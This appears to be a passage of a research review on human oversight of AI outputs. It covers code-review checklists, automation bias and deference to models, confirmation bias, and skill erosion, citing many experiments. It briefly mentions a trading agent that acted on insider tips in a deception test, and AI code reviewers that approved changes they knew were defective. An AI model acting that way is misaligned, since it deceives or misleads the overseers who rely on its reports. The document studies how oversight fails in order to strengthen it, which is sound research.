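Software engineers have studied ways to guide reviewers since the 1970s, when Fagan set out a formal procedure for inspecting code. Many experiments compare people who follow a checklist with people who read however they like. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), people with a checklist found about 35 per cent of the defects and people without one found about 43 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper cites two earlier experiments on written software requirements that also found no benefit from checklists. However, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which a checklist helped undergraduates catch more defects and halved their false alarms.

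Another approach is perspective-based reading, in which a reader takes the viewpoint of someone who will use the document, such as a tester. The 2009 paper cites an experiment on software designs in which these readers found 69 per cent of defects, while readers using a checklist found 70 per cent but took longer.

Braz and colleagues tested checklists on 150 people, most of them working developers. Everyone reviewed the same 160 lines of code, which contained two security flaws. The code wrote a user's unencrypted password to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old scrambling method that attackers can now break quickly.

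| Instructions | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Focus on security | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Focus on security, 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Focus on security, 7-item tailored checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Asking reviewers to focus on security had a large effect. Neither checklist clearly added to it, although both included items relevant to the two flaws.

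The flaws also differ in how people find them. A reviewer who knows that MD5 is broken can recognise the problem in one line, and most of those who missed it despite the security instruction blamed a lack of knowledge or experience. To find the logged password, a reviewer has to trace it from a database query through an error message to the log. People who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the password flaw, but time had no clear relation to finding MD5. We would expect this pattern if only the password flaw had to be worked out, though the difference between the two results could be due to chance.

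Some flaws can't be worked out without domain knowledge. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes code that schedules aircraft maintenance only once a plane has reached its limits on both flying hours and flight cycles, although the convention is to schedule it when the plane reaches either limit. The code is consistent, so a reviewer can't find the error by logic alone. AI reviewers caught between 0 and 100 per cent of such flaws, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. A human reviewer who didn't know the convention would have the same difficulty.

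Habits of checking should be easier to teach. Wen and colleagues' evaluators wrote simple tests and did not try complex values. A course could teach reviewers to try an empty list, negative numbers and very large numbers. Trying negative numbers would expose the flaw in the temperature function. For the passage questions, reviewers could learn to check a quotation against the source before weighing the argument built on it. There is not yet good evidence that teaching either habit makes people better at reviewing AI outputs.

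A catalogue of known errors lets people recognise flaws they would otherwise have to work out. Only one person found the logged password without the security instruction, and that person worked at a bank that emailed its staff warnings about this mistake. But a catalogue helps directly only with the errors it lists.

Among these methods, the general instruction to focus on security has the best evidence of improving detection of unlisted errors. Reviewers who received a definition of a vulnerability but no list found both flaws far more often. However, both flaws were of the kind they had been told to look for, and the researchers had tried to remove all other faults from the code, so the experiment could not show whether focusing on security makes people overlook other problems. *First Come First Served* (2022) cites a somewhat reassuring experiment in which pointing out one bug did not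 make reviewers overlook other types.

### Whether training has a ceiling

An overseer finds a derived flaw by comparing the output with something she knows, can look up or can work out. If a model's answer depends on knowledge that no person has, an instructor can't teach that knowledge, and nobody can write the answer key that practice with feedback requires. Training therefore can't help overseers catch flaws that only this knowledge would reveal, and if developers keep training models on human approval, such flaws will make up a growing share of those that remain.

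Bowkis and colleagues apply a version of this argument to AI systems that do safety research. They distinguish crisp tasks, where people can verify success and experts agree, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong. Their example is the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without good evidence. More training in the physics of the day would hardly have helped, because the experts believed in the aether too. New experiments and a new theory eventually corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues fear that people who wrongly judge a powerful AI system safe may not get the same chance to learn from the mistake.

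The ceiling applies only when a model's output draws on knowledge that no available overseer has. If one overseer lacks that knowledge but others have it, that overseer can study the subject or ask a specialist. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study were probably well below the ceiling, since they missed errors they had the knowledge to catch.

One reply is that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. A model can therefore know far more than its overseer and still give her an answer she can check. This works less well for claims that something never fails. A single list of readings can show that the temperature function is wrong, but the function could pass a thousand tests and still fail on a list nobody tried.

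Another reply is to break the work into parts that people can check. In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined about 200 bugs from each of two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They translated the programs into plain language, and programmers judged that 82 to 83 per cent of the bugs were recognisable in the translations, usually from one line and its neighbours. For the temperature function, that line might read "the best value starts at 0", and a meteorologist who can't program could object to it. However, the programmers had already seen the error messages, so an ordinary user might not notice the same bugs.

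Fox and colleagues tried a similar approach with AI models that check clinical notes for omissions. When asked whether anything was missing, the models were not reliably more likely to flag incomplete notes than complete ones. They did better when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. One version caught 25 per cent of the incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the complete ones. Another caught 37 per cent and wrongly flagged 6 per cent. Both had a d′ of about 1.2, so the second caught more mainly because it flagged notes more readily. A person could follow the same procedure, but these results don't show how much it would help.

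An overseer can check each piece of evidence about a model correctly and still be badly wrong about the model. Bowkis and colleagues are especially concerned about evidence that shares hidden assumptions. Suppose three safety tests each have a one-in-ten chance of passing a dangerous model. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all three pass it is one in a thousand. If they always fail together because they share an assumption, the chance is one in ten.

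Tools can also run the check. Yuan and colleagues use bounded model checking, in which software searches every feasible run of a program, up to a set limit, for one that breaks a stated rule. Given the rule that the highest temperature must be one of the readings, it would find a list that makes the temperature function fail. With this tool, plain-language descriptions and human feedback together, the share of correct programs rose from 29–73 per cent to 65–94 per cent across the conditions tested. But someone still has to decide on the rule, and the software can't check whether the rule reflects what the user wanted. Almost half of the bugs that people could recognise in plain language came from incomplete requests.

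AI reviewers can work without a formal rule, but they make their own mistakes. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the combined findings of AI reviewers matched only 56.7 per cent of planted errors. A reviewer may also find a flaw and fail to act on it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) reports that one Claude model, at its high-effort setting, accepted 28 wrong code changes and named the defect in 16 of those reviews. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models also often reject correct programs, and that more detailed prompts can lead them to report faults that aren't there.

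Still, AI reviewers sometimes check things that people don't. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of published papers, and one remarked that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code to find a particular problem. Other comments show that an expert used Claude Code, itself an AI tool, to check an AI reviewer's claims. Two models can make the same error, so the expert would have stronger evidence if the tool supplied an input that made the code fail and she ran the code on it herself.

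## Deference to a machine that is usually right

An overseer may know enough to find a flaw and still approve the output because a machine produced it. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard evidence against them. She may not look for the flaw, or she may notice a problem and dismiss her own doubt. Either way, she misses the flaw just as she would if she lacked the skill to find it. Her miss rate alone therefore doesn't show what kind of training she needs.

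A tester can separate deference from inability to spot a flaw by showing people the same flawed item with and without the machine's label or answer. Suppose 100 reviewers read a flawed treatment plan and 70 reject it. Another 100, chosen at random from the same pool, read the plan with a note that an AI system approved it, and 45 reject it. About 30 in 100 reviewers miss the flaw even without the note, and the note accounts for roughly 25 more.

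The tester can attribute the same answer to a person or to a machine and change nothing else, which isolates the effect of the machine as a source. Or she can show the machine's answer to one group and withhold it from the other, but this also picks up anchoring, the pull of any answer that people see before forming their own, whoever gave it. To tell whether people failed to check the answer or doubted it and deferred anyway, she also needs a record of what they checked or what they thought before they saw it.

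### Why people give way

Deference is often the right decision for the person making it. Suppose a model answers 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, an overseer working alone answers 80 per cent correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 23 questions in 100, with the model right on about 19 of those and the overseer on about 4. The overseer would therefore score 95 per cent by always accepting the model's answer, compared with 80 per cent by always keeping her own.

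An overseer who wants to be accurate should therefore defer to the model when they disagree, but then she catches none of its errors. The 23 disagreements include four of the model's five errors, so her employer would do better to send all 23 for a closer check than to make her choose between her own answer and the model's.

A good record also discourages checking. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that people are more likely to monitor a machine too little when it is highly reliable. In one study it cites, people caught more of a machine's failures when the machine was less reliable, but still did worse than people working without it. Separately, a reliable machine makes flaws rare, and people are more likely to miss flaws that are rare.

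### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's five answers, a list of which were right, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, randomly attributed to a colleague or to an AI grader. The proposed mark was either too harsh, because four answers were right and the work deserved 8, or too lenient, because only one was right and the work deserved 2. The researchers measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the deserved one.

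In the harsh version, teachers' marks were off by an average of 1.4 points when the proposal came from a colleague and 1.6 when it came from an AI. After the researchers adjusted for teachers' backgrounds and counties, the difference was 0.30 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.10 to 0.50. This difference is the 22 per cent increase that the paper reports as its headline result. The percentage measures the size of the remaining error, not how many teachers corrected the mark.

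In the lenient version, the average error was 1.9 points with a colleague's label and 1.8 with an AI label, a difference that chance could easily explain. The interval for that difference still includes an effect as large as the one in the harsh version. However, Goulas and colleagues tested directly whether the label mattered more in the harsh version and found that it did.

The list made the deserved mark easy to work out, so the label's effect probably wasn't due to teachers being unable to find that mark. But the label explains only a small part of the total error. A teacher who kept the 5 would be off by 3 points, and teachers in the harsh version were off by nearly half that even when a colleague had proposed the mark. Anchoring on the 5 may have contributed, but the experiment can't show how much, because every teacher saw a proposed mark.

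Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took an AI's strictness as a sign of ability. Their analysis attributes about 73 per cent of the label's effect to perceived ability, but this is hard to reconcile with teachers rating the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions. They also asked about ability only after teachers had given their marks. The label's effect appeared strongest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, though the margins of error for some of these groups overlap.

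### Giving up a right answer

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested a common remedy for deference, which is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. In fact, it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third and none of the last.

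Half the participants saw the AI's answer before listening. The others listened, gave a verdict, saw the AI's answer and could then change their minds. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first set to 58 per cent in the last. In the last set, people who gave a verdict first were right 52 per cent of the time, and people who saw the AI's answer first were right 65 per cent of the time. The trial gives no sign that deciding first helps. It doesn't show that deciding first does harm either, because with 24 people in each group the gap could be due to chance.

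Having participants decide before they saw the AI's answer did make their deference visible. Their first verdicts were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so they could still hear the difference between normal and abnormal hearts. In the last set the AI was always wrong, so anyone who switched to its answer gave up a correct one. Participants also became less confident in their first verdicts as the AI got worse, even though those verdicts did not get worse. They seem to have taken the AI's disagreement as evidence that they were wrong.

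Only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked about changes. Real systems rarely fail so fast or so completely. In the last set, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, which may have confused people as well as warned them.

Experience appears to offer some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly and the most experienced 82 per cent. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 20 and 46 per cent. The size of the drop exaggerates the harm of wrong suggestions relative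 to working alone, because right suggestions probably improved the radiologists' accuracy.

### Accuracy on the items the model gets wrong

An overseer's overall accuracy can hide deference, because following a good model raises her score on most items. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, therefore calculate people's accuracy separately for items that the model answers wrongly and items that it answers correctly:

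q₀ = probability that the person is right, given that the model is wrong

q₁ = probability that the person is right, given that the model is right

For oversight, q₀ matters most, because people can correct the model only where it is wrong. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 items. The tasks included deciding whether an AI's message was deceptive and whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers with reasons from Claude Sonnet 4.6, or worked through sub-questions from Gemini 3 Flash, which had already filled in its high-confidence answers.

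The table shows the accuracy of the most common answer among three raters. The q₁ figures are approximate, worked out from the paper's other results.

| | Overall | Model right (q₁) | Model wrong (q₀) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, scored against Sonnet | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
| Sonnet's candidate answers | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% |
| No help, scored against Gemini | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% |
| Gemini's sub-questions | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% |

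Overall accuracy hardly changed, but raters who were given Sonnet's candidates corrected far fewer of its errors. Sonnet got 347 of every 1,000 items wrong. Raters working alone got 127 of those right, compared with 71 for raters who had the candidates.

On the items Sonnet got wrong, raters working alone were wrong 63 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who saw its candidates. Raters would probably have made most of these mistakes without the model. Deference may explain the other 16 points, but Shi and colleagues don't treat the difference as an effect of the assistance, because they collected the conditions in separate studies and have no record that they assigned raters at random. On the two sets of factual questions, the models could also search the web when answering alone but not when assisting raters, so some raters may have seen worse advice than the models'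 scores suggest.

Individual cases look more like deference. In one, a trading agent acted on insider tips and told its manager about them, and the answer key classed the message as honest. Three raters working alone agreed. Three others saw Sonnet's candidate answers, which included both "honest" and "deceptive", and all called the message deceptive, though less confidently than the first three had called it honest. More generally, raters seldom chose the correct candidate when Sonnet ranked a wrong one first. On one set of deception tasks, they did so in 11 per cent of such cases, even though the candidates appeared in random order and raters couldn't see Sonnet's confidence in them.

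### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

People told to check an answer may not test it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on surgery, two areas of law and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, participants estimated the chance that each of two answers was right, then saw GPT-4's answer and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. The researchers had told them that the model was right most of the time but not always. GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly.

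Participants were more confident in the model's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it. That can be a sensible reason to become more confident, since a wrong answer is easier to contradict than a right one. But over many wrong answers, people who weighed their findings correctly would become less confident on average. The experiment had only 12 wrong answers, so a few questions with misleading search results could account for part of the rise.

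Half the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the other participants. Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have scored 75 per cent. Specialists who reviewed the 12 wrong answers judged that only 39 per cent of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

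The participants became more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, but their confidence in wrong answers also rose. Recchia and colleagues attribute that rise to confirmation bias, or favouring information that fits what one already believes. However, nobody researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of this bias from the difficulty of researching surgery or Lojban in 20 minutes.

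A human-model team can also score well without the human examining the model's answers. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked with a language model outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than people who answered incorrectly. They suggest that participants often answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

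Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the model answers three-quarters of any set of questions correctly. If she answers those 40 herself and accepts the model's answers to the other 60, she gets 85 right, compared with the model's 75. But she accepts all 15 of the model's wrong answers among the 60. Her advantage over the model disappears as the questions get harder and she knows fewer of the answers.

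### Not looking, and looking without seeing

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) recorded what people checked before they followed wrong advice. Eighty-eight engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The students had first learned to diagnose faults without the aid and passed a test of that skill, and the researchers warned them to check every diagnosis. At the end of the session, after at least five correct diagnoses in a row, the aid gave a wrong one.

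Eleven students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Six had not checked all the readings they needed to see that it was wrong. The other five had, but four of them seem not to have taken in what they saw. The remaining student may have noticed the contradiction and trusted the aid anyway.

Eleven people are too few to estimate how common each cause is, but the result shows that a log of what reviewers opened is weak evidence that they checked it. If an employer requires reviewers to open every file in a code change, they may open more files without reviewing the code more closely. Asking them to state what a file does, or to predict a test's result before running it, would reveal more about whether they checked the code.

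### Training against deference

Researchers disagree about whether training can help. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. But *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites a flight-simulator experiment in which people did better than a control group after learning about automation bias and being encouraged to verify the system. Working in a crew of two did not protect people from the bias.

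Letting people experience a failure seems to work better than warning them about one. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, half the students received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. Students with the early experience also checked slightly more of the relevant readings throughout (97 per cent against 92). Whether the aid had given 5 or 20 correct diagnoses beforehand made no clear difference.

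The benefit may be limited to the kind of failure people have experienced. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used a similar simulator with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. All 23 participants were told that the aid might fail. For about half of them, it also missed two faults during training. When it first missed a fault in the main session, 80 per cent of those who had only been warned failed to notice in time, compared with 18 per cent of those who had seen misses in training.

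By the second missed fault, the figures were 22 and 18 per cent, so one real failure had helped the first group nearly as much as training had helped the second. Training might still be worthwhile if the first failure does the most damage. But when the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74 per cent of participants followed it, with no difference between the groups, so practice with missed alarms had not made them more careful about diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues report the reverse pattern from an earlier experiment, in which wrong diagnoses during training made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch for missed alarms.

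By analogy, a course that shows overseers a model inventing sources may teach them to check citations without making them look for omissions. Trainers would need to show each important kind of failure, but they can't show undiscovered ones. Planting flaws in ordinary work could refresh this training if overseers learn afterwards which ones they missed. These simulator experiments were small, used engineering students and lasted hours, so they don't show how long the effect would persist at work.

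Training against deference can also go too far. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. Participants in the heart-sound trial deferred too little when the AI was right 90 per cent of the time, which left them less accurate than the AI, and too much once it failed.

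A test of such training therefore has to measure q₁ as well as q₀. Suppose a model is right about 90 of 100 items. Before a course, an overseer rejects 2 of its 10 wrong answers and 4 of its 90 right ones. Afterwards, she rejects 5 of the wrong ones and 30 of the right ones. She catches more than twice as many errors because she distrusts the model more, but she has become worse at telling its wrong answers from its right ones, and her d′ has fallen from about 0.9 to 0.4.

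Changing what overseers see may help more than a training course. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Jain and colleagues in which raters relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict. The team that ran the grading experiment is developing a training programme for teachers, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. Rigissa Megalokonomou, a member of the team, says that telling people AI can be wrong isn't enough, and that they need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail.

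### Whether oversight erodes skill

People who only approve a machine's work may lose the ability to judge it. Schlicker and colleagues raise this possibility, citing a 2025 observational study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies. The worry is plausible because perceptual skill comes from practice, and people who accept a machine's answers get little practice in forming their own. But an observational study can't easily separate lost skill from other changes, such as a different mix of patients or a heavier workload.

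The heart-sound trial doesn't settle the question either, because although participants' unaided accuracy held up over 40 recordings, a single session is too short for a trained skill to fade. Their confidence fell, however, which suggests that people may stop using a skill they still have.

Overseeing AI may affect the skills of experienced people and newcomers differently. An experienced programmer who reviews AI-written code may lose some fluency but still remember what usually goes wrong, which a newcomer who has only ever approved such code may never learn. Reviewing could even build skill if the overseer reached her own verdict first and later found out whether she was right. In a trial by Schlicker and colleagues, deciding first didn't improve verdicts. They suggest it may still help preserve diagnostic skill, but they did not test that.

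A convincing test of whether using the AI erodes overseers' skill would randomly assign some of them to do part of their work without it for several months, then test everyone unaided. An employer could get an earlier warning by regularly giving overseers comparable flawed items with and without the machine's answer. If scores fell both with and without the answer, overseers might be losing skill, or the flaws might have become harder to catch. Repeating some older items would help show which. If scores fell only when overseers saw the machine's answer, growing deference would be the likelier cause.
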